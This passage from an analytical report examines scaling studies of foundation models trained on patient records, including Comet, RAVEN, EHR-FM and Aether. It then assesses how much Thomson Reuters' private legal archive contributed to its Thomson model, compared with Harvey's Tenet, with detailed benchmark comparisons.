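With ten times the computing power, both the model and its training data should therefore grow about 3.3-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues found almost the same balance for text. The ratio between the two was very different, however. Waxler and colleagues put the best ratio at about 1,000 tokens per parameter, 50 times the Chinchilla figure. They then trained three models:

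| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Passes over the training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet-S | 62 million | 90 billion | 0.7 |
| Comet-M | 119 million | 160 billion | 1.2 |
| Comet-L | 1 billion | 1.7 trillion | 12.5 |

Larger models did better on nearly every clinical task. For predicting hospital readmission within 30 days of discharge, the AUROC rose from 0.706 for Comet-S to 0.723 for Comet-M and 0.770 for Comet-L. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores rose along an S-shaped curve as the training loss fell, and for most tasks the curve had not yet flattened.

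### Comet against purpose-built models

Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks. For most of these tasks, they also trained purpose-built models on up to 5 million patient histories from the same records and compared Comet with whichever did best. This was usually XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

Their results cover 66 such comparisons, counting three versions of the hospital length-of-stay prediction task as one. In the table, a lower average error is better for visits and length of stay, and a higher AUROC is better for everything else.

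| Tasks | Number | Comet-L better | Equal | Comet-L worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of type 2 diabetes | 14 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Outcomes of high blood pressure | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Outcomes of hyperlipidaemia | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Flare-ups of a chronic disease | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| First diagnosis of a disease | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Telling similar diseases apart | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Visits, length of stay and readmission | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
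| Total | 66 | 42 | 2 | 22 |

The other 12 tasks were to predict what would happen during a single visit. Comet easily outperformed the only baseline for these tasks, a list of the patient's past events.

The total supports the researchers' summary that Comet generally matched or outperformed the purpose-built models. But 18 of Comet-L's 42 wins came from one group of tasks in which the purpose-built models did poorly. These tasks involved predicting which of nine liver, bile-duct and pancreatic diseases, or which of nine rheumatic diseases, a patient would turn out to have. The purpose-built models had learned to pick out each disease among patients of all kinds, but the patients in each test all had one of nine similar diseases. The purpose-built models' AUROCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and many of them did no better than guessing. Without this group, Comet-L won 24 comparisons and lost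 22.

Comet's early warnings for these diseases are also hard to interpret. For most of the 18, Comet-L gave more than a quarter of patients at least a 10% risk of the correct disease weeks before the diagnosis. But a doctor who suspects liver cancer will order tests before diagnosing it, and those tests are in the records Comet uses. Waxler and colleagues did not check how often the model flagged a disease before the doctor suspected it.

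Comet-L failed most clearly with patients whose doctors were changing their treatment for hyperlipidaemia (high levels of fats such as cholesterol in the blood), losing all eight comparisons. Its AUROC for predicting a heart attack within a year was 0.809, against 0.855 for the best purpose-built model. For predicting a stroke, it was 0.815 against 0.855. Waxler and colleagues say the reasons are unclear.

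Comet-L had the same weakness in the other patient groups. It won one and tied one of the 16 tasks on heart attacks, strokes, heart failure or diseased arteries across diabetes, high blood pressure and hyperlipidaemia. On the eight tasks about worsening kidney disease, it won seven and tied one. The lack of blood pressure readings cannot explain the difference, because the purpose-built models did not have them either. One possibility is that kidney disease progresses gradually and can be tracked through repeated blood tests, which a simulation can follow, while a stroke is a single event that few simulated futures will contain.

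In predicting first diagnoses, Comet-L had the lower AUROC for five of the six diseases but the higher AUPRC for all six. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, puts more weight on the share of patients flagged as high-risk who go on to develop the disease, which is often what a clinic needs to know when the disease is rare.

These comparisons test whether one large model can replace many small, purpose-built ones. They don't measure the value of owning the records, because the small models were also trained on Cosmos.

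### When the patients run out

Comet-L trained for 12.5 passes over 136 billion tokens. The full dataset has 151 billion tokens, which would imply eleven passes, but 15 billion of them belonged to the test patients and were excluded from training.

Comet-M was already trained on almost every record at least once, so the improvement from Comet-M to Comet-L came from a larger model and more repetition, with no new patients. Epic got more out of the same archive by spending more on computing, but this is not evidence that a larger archive would have helped.

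At 1,000 tokens per parameter, 136 billion tokens are enough to train a model with 136 million parameters without repeating data. That is tiny for a language model, but training anything larger at this ratio would require repetition, even with one of the world's largest collections of patient records. The fitted exponents imply that a model with ten times Comet-L's computing budget should have about 3.3 billion parameters and train on 5.5 trillion tokens. This would require 40 passes over the same records, about the point at which Muennighoff and colleagues found no benefit from further repetition of text. If all of Cosmos as it stood in early 2026 were usable, roughly 325 billion tokens, the model would need 17 passes. At its recent pace of growth, Cosmos would take about seven years to reach the 1.7 trillion tokens that Comet-L used.

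Epic can also add more detail about the same patients. Epic says it designed the models to improve as it includes more kinds of data. Doctors' notes alone could add a great deal of text.

### Experiments with fewer patients

In a smaller study, *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) enlarged the model but not the archive of electronic health records (EHRs). They used MIMIC-IV, a database of emergency and intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. MIMIC-IV is specialised but not proprietary in the usual sense, since researchers elsewhere can use it. The training set held 267 million tokens, about a five-hundredth of Comet's.

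The AUROC for predicting readmission within 30 days rose from 0.68 with 1 million parameters to 0.74 with 9 million, then stayed within about 0.01 of that up to 256 million. Zhang and colleagues estimated that gains stopped at about 28 million parameters. Their fitted scaling laws imply that larger models need more than 10 billion training tokens, nearly 40 times what the researchers had. The larger models began to memorise the training records, so the researchers had to stop training early.

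Neither of these studies isolates the effect of adding patients, but Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) did in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*. They used private records from NYU Langone Health in New York to train a model called RAVEN on 10%, 25%, 50% or all of about 900,000 patients. The full set contained about 430 million tokens. They tried eight model sizes and trained each model until it stopped improving, which took 10 to 20 passes through the data.

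The selected model had 144 million parameters when trained on all the patients and 47 million when trained on half or fewer. Increasing the data from a tenth of the patients to all of them raised the average AUROC for seven diseases from 0.755 to 0.780 over two years, and from 0.723 to 0.752 over five. Each doubling of the number of patients added a little under 0.01 on average.

Adding parameters helped even less once the model was past a very small size. With all the patients, the five-year AUROC was 0.706 at 0.7 million parameters, 0.748 at 2.8 million and only 0.752 at 144 million. Gao and colleagues conclude that more patients would probably help more than a larger model. That is reasonable for a single hospital system, though at the measured rate, gaining about another 0.03 would take ten times as many patients.

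#### Predicting what is already known

Also unlike Comet, RAVEN predicts all the events of the next visit at once. Gao and colleagues designed it this way because the events of one visit often have no meaningful order. To estimate a five-year risk, they have it predict a visit five years ahead, which takes one calculation instead of dozens of simulations.

Chronic diagnoses such as diabetes recur at visit after visit, and a model can score well by copying them from the patient's history. Gao and colleagues reduced the reward for this by multiplying the loss on each event that occurs by a weight

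w = λ^c

where c is the number of times the event already appears in the patient's record. With λ at 0.5, a first diagnosis counts fully and a diagnosis that has appeared three times counts one-eighth. A minimum weight keeps any event from dropping out altogether. This improved the average two-year AUROC only slightly, from 0.772 to 0.780. At stronger settings, the model caught more new diseases on time but got worse at predicting events overall, including repeats.

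A falling loss can therefore overstate what a model trained on patient records has learned about future illness. Waxler and colleagues guarded against this in their first-diagnosis tasks by excluding anyone who already had the disease. Comet did relatively poorly on those tasks, as measured by AUROC.

#### Records from another country

*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes EHR-FM, a model that predicts 11 cancers and cardiovascular diseases a year ahead. The researchers combined records from more than 3 million people in Taiwan and 2 million in the United States, translated both countries' codes into one system, partly with a language model, and gave each code its own token. The combined data came to 9.5 billion tokens.

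In the EHR-FM study, the best model size grew as C^0.34 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.69, where C is the computing budget. With ten times the computing power, the model should be 2.2 times as large and its training data 4.9 times as large, so data become scarce sooner than under Comet's law. However, the study used far fewer tokens per parameter overall. Its listed budget for a model with 1 billion parameters allows about 33, assuming six operations per parameter per token, compared with Comet's 1,000. Comet's ratio therefore does not hold for medical data in general. Part of the gap may arise because the two groups encode records very differently, and EHR-FM has a vocabulary of more than 225,000 tokens.

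Larger versions did better on the American patients, with average AUROC rising from 90.1% at 160 million parameters to 92.2% at 2.4 billion, and AUPRC from 31.3% to 35.3%. On the Taiwanese patients, AUROC stayed at about 95% while AUPRC rose from 71.5% to 75.7%.

Sun and colleagues also compared new foreign records with repeated local ones. They pretrained three 160-million-parameter models on 6 billion tokens each, then fine-tuned and tested them on American patients' records.

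| Pretraining data | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 29.0% |
| 6 billion Taiwanese tokens, one pass | 89.8% | 31.6% |
| 100 million American tokens, 60 passes | 91.0% | 32.5% |
| 100 million American tokens, 30 passes, plus 3 billion Taiwanese tokens | 91.2% | 33.4% |

Sun and colleagues stress that the mixture performed best. More surprisingly, 100 million local tokens repeated 60 times gave better results than 6 billion new tokens from another health system. This is somewhat encouraging for hospitals with modest archives.

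Another of their tests gives a hospital less reason to expect an advantage from its own records. On six diagnosis tasks with Stanford patients, EHR-FM beat CLMBR, a model of similar size that Stanford researchers had trained on the records of 2.6 million of the hospital's own patients, when both learned from the same small number of labelled examples. RAVEN, which got no labelled examples, came close to the best Stanford models on two of the six tasks, but it trailed the best one on all six when those models could use every labelled example.

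### Scaling with waveforms

Hospitals also record continuous signals, such as heart rhythms and breathing. *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* (Li, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) describes Aether, a family of models with 20 million to 2.1 billion parameters. The researchers cut the signals into slices of a fifth of a second, hid 30% of the slices, and trained the models to reconstruct the hidden ones. They then froze each model and fitted a simple classifier on top of it for each of eight clinical tasks, such as predicting sepsis.

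They fitted this law to the average error, R, which is 1 minus the AUROC:

R = 1 / (2 + P^g / (A/N^a + B/D^b))

P is the number of patients with labelled outcomes for each task, N is the number of parameters and D is the hours of signal in pretraining. With no labelled patients, R is 0.5, the same as guessing. The fitted exponents are a = 0.513, b = 0.050 and g = 0.296. The fit excluded the 2.1-billion-parameter model, and its predictions for that model were off by an average of 0.9 percentage points.

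The exponent for pretraining hours is so small that doubling the hours shrinks the data term by only 3.4%. For a model with 720 million parameters and about 4,000 labelled patients, the formula predicts that 300 times as much pretraining would raise the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.71. With that longer pretraining, increasing the number of labelled patients tenfold, from about 400 to 4,000, would raise it from 0.63 to 0.71. Expert labels, which hospitals usually have to pay for, were therefore much more valuable than extra hours of signal.

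Li and colleagues conclude from the law that a tenfold increase in computing power should go into a model 1.2 times as large, trained on 8.2 times as many hours of recordings. Those hours can include repeats. The researchers had only 398,204 hours of recordings, from a public research database, and their longest run covered 36.3 million hours by passing through them 91 times. Only the smallest model trained for that long. The law counts a repeated hour as equal to a new one, so it mostly measures the benefit of longer training, and a hospital cannot use it to estimate the value of new recordings. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) also deals with repeated data, and adapts the Chinchilla method, which assumes a single pass, to models that make many.

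The fitted laws agree that models of medical data improve predictably, but they disagree widely on how to spend a tenfold increase in computing power:

| Source | Unique training data | Growth in model size | Growth in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 267 million tokens | 3.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Waxler and colleagues | 136 billion tokens | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| Sun and colleagues | about 7.6 billion tokens | 2.2 times | 4.9 times |
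| Li and colleagues | 398,204 hours | 1.2 times | 8.2 times |

The amount of data does not explain the order, and the groups used different tokens, patients and training methods. To plan a large model, a hospital would first have to run its own small experiments.

### Record models against language models

Two of the groups tested language models on the same clinical predictions. Sun and colleagues turned the codes into text and fine-tuned two language models on it, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B and BioMedLM, which had already been trained on biomedical text. On the American patients, Qwen2.5-3B had an average AUROC of 86.4% and BioMedLM 74.2%, compared with 90.1% for the smallest version of EHR-FM, which had about a twentieth of Qwen's parameters. On AUPRC, Qwen2.5-3B (22.2%) also scored lower than LightGBM (25.3%), a decision-tree method that takes far less computing power to run.

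Gao and colleagues tested MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Google's open Gemma model that had not been trained on the NYU records. They gave it each patient's history as text, asked for the probability of a disease, and averaged up to 50 answers.

| Model | Training on NYU records | Two-year AUROC | Five-year AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | Yes | 0.780 | 0.752 |
| BERT-type record model | Yes, with fine-tuning for each disease | 0.767 | 0.757 |
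| Three next-token record models | Yes | 0.626–0.662 | 0.638–0.659 |
| MedGemma-27B | No | 0.659 | 0.638 |

RAVEN clearly performed best, but MedGemma did about as well as the three models trained on 900,000 patients' records with the usual next-token method, and it outperformed two of them on two-year predictions. For heart attacks within two years, MedGemma scored 0.748, while none of the three exceeded 0.604. Private records gave an advantage only with a suitable training method. Comet also relies on next-token simulation but was trained on over a hundred times as many patients, so its results could compare differently.

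Both comparisons favour the record models. Qwen2.5-3B is small, and MedGemma was only prompted. Neither group tested a leading general model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, or fine-tuned a large language model on the records. Their results show that language models that are small or not fine-tuned on the records are worse than the record models at forecasting from codes, but they don't show how a current model would do.

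### Would the records improve a general model?

Comet's scaling curves can't be used to predict what would happen if a general laboratory bought Cosmos. Comet's loss measures how well it predicts medical codes, not how well a chatbot explains a test result or writes a discharge letter. Comet also started from random weights, so its early gains include basic facts about medicine that a general model has already learned from textbooks and papers.

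A small experiment by Sun and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They used a 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, an older general language model, to predict breast cancer in American patients from records written out as text.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, fine-tuned | 89.8% | 13.4% |
| Pythia, continued pretraining on records, then fine-tuned | 91.0% | 15.1% |
| Same size, pretrained on records as text from scratch | 88.7% | 11.4% |
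| EHR-FM, pretrained on codes from scratch | 91.8% | 17.7% |

Continued pretraining on the records helped. General pretraining helped too, since Pythia did better than the model trained only on record text. But continued pretraining did not increase the share of cancers Pythia caught at a fixed low rate of false alarms (27.7%, against 28.0% without it). The experiment covers one disease and one very small model, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether Pythia got better or worse at anything else.

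The form of the records was part of the problem. A code takes one token in EHR-FM, but its written name takes several, and the rest of a long disease name is easy to predict from its first few letters. The loss on the text quickly fell to almost zero because the model had memorised the names, and only the first token of each name still required a prediction about the patient. Writing records out as text therefore multiplies the tokens without adding information, so a large token count can mislead a general laboratory that is offered the records.

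A proper test of the pool claim would require continuing a capable general model's pretraining twice for the same number of tokens, once with patient records in the mixture and once without, then comparing the two resulting models on forecasting, medical questions and ordinary tasks. Until someone runs that test, these studies support the field claim for models built to read records but do not establish the pool claim.

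## What did training on a private legal archive achieve?

Thomson Reuters has come closest to running such a test, with legal text in place of patient records. The company trained Qwen3.5-397B, a capable open model, on part of its private archive to make a model called Thomson. In the company's own tests, Thomson is clearly better than Qwen at legal work and about as good as the leading closed models of mid-2026. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the archive, because the company also changed several other things.

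The project began after Thomson Reuters bought Safe Sign Technologies, an AI research start-up, in 2024. Thomson Reuters launched the model, called Thomson, on 24 August 2026. The company stressed that the model costs a fraction as much to train and run as comparable models, and that it fully owns and controls the model (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

### From Qwen to Thomson

Chen and colleagues describe four kinds of training that used very different amounts of computing. The table shows the computing used for each in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), including time on the chips that ran the grading models.

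| Stage | Training material | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Value re-alignment | Corrected answers, many on politically contested topics | 210 |
| Continued pretraining | 200 billion tokens of company documents, synthetic text based on them, and general text | 36,300 |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers, many built from company documents | 1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, many of them written by experts, with graded answers | 50,500 |

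Value re-alignment brings the model's answers on contested subjects into line with a publicly written set of principles. It produces an intermediate model called Snowdon. This stage did not use the archive, although experts corrected answers on many subjects, including some on law.

The developers trained the model on the company's documents during continued pretraining, then merged the result with the earlier weights to limit forgetting. They also used the archive in later stages. In preference training, the model sees two answers to the same question and learns to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. To produce many such pairs, the developers had a model read a document and write a question that the document answers. A second model could read the document, which served as the answer key, and give hints, while the model in training had to reason from the question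 alone.

They also built pairs from the structure of court opinions. Software extracted the facts, issues and legal rules from an opinion and recorded which rule the court had applied to which issue. In one example, prosecutors had allegedly directed a police investigation and claimed immunity from being sued. The better answer lists the rules on immunity that the court relied on. The worse answer lists rules from the same opinion about when a city or a state is liable, which are correct but don't settle the issue.

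Reinforcement learning started with short tasks and moved on to whole legal research projects. The model had up to an hour per attempt to search the company's databases and write a report with citations. It earned rewards for citing real authorities and, in some of the training, for making claims that the cited documents support. Other rewards depended on lists of points that experts thought a good answer should cover.

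The three-week final run cost less than $450,000. Continued pretraining used 41% of its chip-hours, so its share by that measure was less than $190,000. Chen and colleagues say that most of the $40 million spent on the whole effort went into research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. Training on the archive therefore cost much less than preparing it and working out how to train on it.

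### Results by category

Chen and colleagues gave all the models the same prompts, and the same tools where a test provided any. They report these average scores, in per cent:

| Category | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 75.6 | 78.1 | 76.5 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 | 80.2 | 84.6 | 83.8 |
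| Journalism | 77.2 | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.0 | 79.0 | 66.3 |
| General abilities | 73.5 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| Overall | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

The overall average also includes tests of political neutrality and robustness.

Thomson gained about five points in law over Qwen, a real improvement for three weeks of training. It matched Opus in law but trailed it in the other categories. GLM-5.2, an open model from another developer, came within 0.3 points of Thomson in law without access to the archive.

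Thomson's lead over Gemini in law depends on a single test, the Legal Agent Benchmark from the legal software company Harvey. Thomson scored 85.7 on it and Gemini 55.5. Gemini is slightly ahead on the average of the other nine legal categories, at 77.8 to 77.6.

More than half of Thomson's overall gain of 5.5 points over Qwen comes from two of the 24 scores in the average. One is political neutrality, which rose from 51.5 to 97.3. This was the purpose of re-alignment and has nothing to do with legal archives. The other is the score for long documents, which rose from 53.0 to 75.3. Snowdon had already scored 74.6 on the same tests, although re-alignment was not meant to teach the model to handle long documents. A Qwen model less than a tenth the size of the large one scored 73.8. The most likely explanation is that something went wrong when the large Qwen model was tested. Thomson's overall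 lead over Qwen is just under three points without the two scores, and its gain in general abilities shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.9 without the long-document score.

Thomson also got worse at some tasks. Its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, far below Opus's 57.4. The results show other losses too, although Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only domain with mild forgetting.

General factuality fell from 76.2 to 73.7. The model's score on short factual questions barely changed (54.4, against 54.1 for Qwen), so it had not forgotten facts. It also still noticed contradictions between documents 99% of the time. By elimination, the loss must have come from the rest of the test, which covers questions that the supplied documents do not answer. A lawyer would want a model to be good at recognising such questions.

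The robustness score fell more, from 66.7 to 60.3. This category combines two legal tests. In one, the user tells the model to rely on an overruled precedent, and the model should refuse to build an argument on it. In the other, the question lacks facts the model needs, such as the jurisdiction, and the model should point this out. Thomson's score on missing facts rose from 52.7 to 57.9, so if the two tests count equally, its score on overruled precedents must have dropped from about 81 to 63. The same calculation gives Opus about 99 on overruled precedents. This weakness is more worrying than the one in coding, because lawyers are supposed to trust the product.

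The archive probably did not cause most of these losses, because Snowdon already had them. Re-alignment had cut the coding score to 40.9, factuality to 71.7 and robustness to 42.2. Later training recovered part of the lost factuality and much of the lost robustness.

### How much came from the archive?

Snowdon makes it possible to separate the effect of re-alignment from everything that followed. The results vary greatly from test to test.

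| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 78.8 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| Contract understanding | 68.4 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Legal summarisation | 82.5 | 87.9 | 90.0 |
| Legal reasoning | 66.5 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| Document processing | 74.1 | 71.2 | 79.7 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |

LegalBench is a collection of 162 mostly short tasks, such as spotting a legal issue or interpreting a clause. Re-alignment produced all of the model's gains on LegalBench and in contract understanding, before any training on the archive. It also produced most of the gains in summarisation and legal reasoning.

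Chen and colleagues do not explain why training on values would improve these scores. The training may have changed the form of the answers. Harvey points out that LegalBench's standard grader requires an exact match, so a model that adds a few words to the right answer gets no credit. If Snowdon's answers matched the expected format more often than Qwen's, its score could have risen without any new knowledge of law.

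Scores on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark followed the opposite pattern. The model receives a client's files and must produce finished work, such as a memo or a marked-up contract, which a grader checks against a long list of criteria. Re-alignment cut the score by 14 points and the later stages raised it by 29, leaving it 15 points above Qwen's.

Practice on similar tasks could account for much of this gain. Reinforcement learning included tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's, in which the model had to inspect supplied documents, work with files and produce a document. Results from the small version of Thomson fit this explanation. It also went through continued pretraining, but it skipped the second round of preference training, which focuses on multi-step research with tools. On Harvey's benchmark, it gained only about four points over its starting model, from 69.5 to 73.4. The two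 versions differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence.

The research reports also need to be compared with Qwen, the model before re-alignment. Chen and colleagues highlight the rise in factuality, the share of claims that the cited sources support, from 0.71 for Snowdon to 0.83 for Thomson on legal reports. Qwen had scored 0.85, so training only restored most of what had been lost. Thomson improved on Qwen in completeness, from 0.82 to 0.87 for law and from 0.63 to 0.75 for tax. During reinforcement learning, it was rewarded for covering points on the same kind of expert-written list used to score completeness.

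#### What the model knows without documents

If training on the archive gave Thomson a lot of legal knowledge that general models lack, the clearest sign should be better scores on questions it answers from memory. Three of the tests use such questions.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bar exam, multiple choice | 86.8 | 88.0 | 90.8 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
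| Law-school exams | 83.5 | 79.8 | 82.9 | 93.9 | 91.0 |
| Hard professional questions | 29.2 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 29.3 |

Thomson beat Snowdon by two to three points on each, possibly because of the archive. But it did no better than Qwen on the law-school exams, and Opus and Gemini easily beat it on both kinds of exam. General models appear to have learned textbook law very well from public sources.

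Exams may be a poor measure of what a legal publisher's archive contains. They cover settled principles that every law student learns, while much of Westlaw's value to lawyers comes from details such as a local filing rule or the later history of an obscure case. A fair test of the archive would cover those details without letting the model look anything up. Some of the company's own tests come closer to this kind of work, but most of them supply the relevant text.

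#### The missing comparison

None of the ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of the training) isolates the effect of the private content. The closest is the sweep of merging settings, which included models that skipped continued pretraining but had the same amount of post-training. The best models with continued pretraining outperformed these in both the professional domains and general tasks, which is good evidence that continued pretraining as a whole was useful.

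The sweep is weaker evidence that the archive helped, because it does not show how many points continued pretraining added, and company documents made up only a third of the training text. Later training also used questions built from company documents, so a model that skips continued pretraining can still learn from the archive.

Other ablations found separate gains from post-training. The first round of preference training raised scores by 5.6% on legal summarisation and 4.7% on legal reasoning, relative to the scores before it. Training the model on complete research projects improved five of six measures of report quality, especially factuality and completeness.

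Chen and colleagues also had Qwen write three answers to each question and then combine them into one. This raised Qwen's average across four groups of tests from 65.1 to 71.2, close to the 71.9 that Thomson scored with a single answer. They argue that this favours training, since Thomson needs only about a quarter of the computing per question. But combining answers can't supply facts that Qwen has never seen, so the result also suggests that much of Thomson's advantage on these tests comes from doing reliably what Qwen could already do some of the time.

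The company could settle the matter by repeating the whole process with public legal text, such as free court opinions and statutes, instead of its own documents, and comparing the two models. It had some of what it needed, because DatologyAI developed its method on small open models, using public text as a substitute for the archive. A direct comparison at full scale would add perhaps half a million dollars to a $40 million project.

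### The unused nine-tenths

Joel Hron, the company's technology chief, and Jonathan Schwarz, its head of AI research, wrote in July that training had used less than 10% of the company's proprietary content. LawNext observed that this implies plenty of room for improvement. There is probably some, because the training loss fell along a power law as the number of training tokens grew. More text of the same quality should lower the loss again, by a smaller amount each time.

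DatologyAI started from a pool of over 19 trillion public and private tokens and discarded more than 98% of it. The filters kept documents that were well written, dense with information or relevant to the work the model would do. Chen and colleagues describe the selected text as the highest-quality data, so the rest should be worth less per token. They still expect a larger data pool to bring further gains.

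Even if all the content were equally good, returns would diminish. Going from a tenth of the archive to all of it takes about 3.3 doublings. On the web text that Kim and colleagues studied, each doubling produced about 85% of the gain from the one before. If the last doubling of the company's data had added one point on legal tests, the rest of the archive would add a little over two points at that rate. That could be enough to overtake a rival with a similar score, but it is a modest return on ten times as much content.

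The company could test this with runs it has already done. The merging sweep included runs of four lengths, so it must contain legal scores for four amounts of the same mixture. A graph of those scores at a fixed learning rate would show whether they were still rising at the longest run. Chen and colleagues instead report the runs by training strength, which also depends on the learning rate and so doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

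### Were the tests fair?

Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist who writes LawNext, criticised the first benchmark results when the company published them at the end of July. Thomson came first in only three of the seven rows in the headline comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 beat it on LegalBench, and it came last in coding.

Ambrogi also found that the test conditions differed. Thomson used test-time scaling, which spends extra computing on each answer, while GPT-5.5 ran without its reasoning mode, which usually makes it weaker on hard problems. Hron replied that test-time scaling had raised Thomson's overall average only from 0.787 to 0.789. The evaluation of GPT-5.5 with reasoning had taken too long to finish before publication, and Hron expected reasoning to improve the scores, though not dramatically. Hron also argued that rival companies may use similar techniques and that outsiders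 cannot check whether they do.

The effect on the average was small, but it mattered for one of Thomson's three wins. In July the company reported a score of 35.2% for Thomson on a set of hard legal questions, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 33.3% and Opus at 31.5%. The technical report's main results are for single answers, and Thomson's score there is 31.6% on the same questions, level with Opus and below GPT-5.5's July score. The report's main comparison uses GPT-5.4, so it does not show how Thomson compares with GPT-5.5 in reasoning mode.

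Ambrogi also objected that, in a legal research test, Thomson could search Westlaw while its rivals had only the open web. The company replied that it had also tested rivals with access to its content and that Thomson remained competitive. That comparison tests how well the models look things up, so it cannot show what the model learned in training.

Ambrogi's last point was that nobody outside the company had verified the results. Hron agreed that outside validation was important but said internal tests were needed too, because they reflect customers' actual work. Many of the legal tests are internal. They allow the company to measure tasks that public benchmarks miss, and rivals cannot have trained on the questions. However, the same organisation wrote the tests and the training tasks, and several categories, such as drafting and transactional work, appear in both under the same names.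 The developers kept the test questions separate from the training questions, but Thomson had still been trained on the format and style of answer that its graders wanted, while its rivals had not.

There is little outside evidence. Vals AI, an independent testing company, ran Thomson on three benchmarks for the technical report. With single answers, Thomson scored 73.4% on legal research, 44.0% on tax and 39.0% on financial analysis. Combining answers raised these scores to 78.6%, 52.8% and 42.1%. Chen and colleagues do not list rivals' scores alongside these.

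Thomson Reuters first used the model to run Tabular Analysis, a feature of its legal assistant CoCounsel that extracts information from large sets of documents. According to LawNext, the company planned to bring the model into its other legal and tax products over the following year. When it reported its third-quarter results in November, the company said it was still discussing commercial opportunities for the model with customers (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

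### A legal model without an archive

Most earlier legal language models learned from text that anyone could obtain. LEGAL-BERT, from 2020, was a small model trained on legislation, court cases and contracts. SaulLM-7B, from 2024, continued the pretraining of an open model on about 30 billion tokens of legal text. Harvey and OpenAI took the same approach when they built a custom model together, starting with Delaware case law and expanding to all US case law, about 10 billion tokens. According to OpenAI, general models at the time reasoned well but lacked the knowledge legal work requires.

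Harvey took a different approach with Tenet, its first in-house model, which it presented in August 2026. Harvey started from Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that Tenet is meant to replace OpenAI's models in Harvey's product, although OpenAI is one of Harvey's backers. Harvey also wants to help law firms build specialised models that they own, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Tenet, Nashville, Legal Innovators +* (2026).

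Harvey trained Kimi with reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated client matters, without first continuing its pretraining on legal text. Each matter had a short request written as if by a law firm partner, a folder of documents, and a list of criteria for the finished work. The model attempted each task eight times, another model graded the attempts, and training reinforced what the better attempts did. The data were synthetic, public or written by experts, and Harvey says it used no customer data. Training used about 150 chips over two months, which is more than twice the chip-hours of Thomson's final run if the chips ran continuously.

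On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, Tenet completed almost twice as many of the held-out tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points. Its scores on tests of legal knowledge hardly changed. For example, its score on a set of hard professional questions went from 36.0% to 36.8%, within the margin of error.

Tenet's results also have weaknesses. Harvey wrote the benchmark and designed the training tasks to share its structure. Tenet came first on a related benchmark for contract work, but its gain of two percentage points over Kimi K3 amounts to one task out of 50. Harvey also tested Tenet on legal tasks it had not seen in training, which came from Mercor, the company that recruits professionals to create training data. Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) but compared the result with rivals' published scores. The harness alone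 raised Kimi K3's score from 58.8% to 67.5%, so the comparison favours Tenet.

Even so, Tenet is evidence against crediting the archive for Thomson Reuters's large gain on the same benchmark. Harvey improved an open model's performance on long legal tasks with practice and expert grading alone. Thomson Reuters used experts too, along with 175 years of content, but it has not shown that the content was necessary for this kind of work. Harvey's change of method also suggests that general models' lack of legal knowledge was less of an obstacle by 2026 than when Harvey worked with OpenAI.

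Harvey has also tried something closer to training on a private archive. With a company called Engram, it trained a 27-billion-parameter model on the files of an invented law firm, about 100 million tokens, which the model stored partly in its weights and partly in written notes. The model met over 15% more of the criteria on tasks such as finding a precedent, and it used 58% fewer tokens per completed task because it searched less. Using invented files avoided the problem of client confidentiality, but the experiment did not establish how well the method would work on real ones.

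As of 19 November, Vals AI's independent leaderboard for Harvey's benchmark, *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), included neither Thomson nor Tenet among its 44 models. The leader, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27% of the tasks, because one unmet criterion fails a task. Kimi K3 completed 13%. If each task had 50 criteria, the average in Harvey's training tasks, and a model had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one, it would complete about 15% of the tasks.

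Thomson's score of 85.7 must be a share of criteria, since no model completes close to that percentage of tasks. At that rate, Thomson's model would miss about seven criteria in a task with 50. The score cannot be compared directly with Gemini's 96.3%, because Harvey has since replaced a faulty document and removed 17 criteria that no model could meet, and Vals AI now counts the remaining criteria more generously.

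## Do larger general models erase the advantage?

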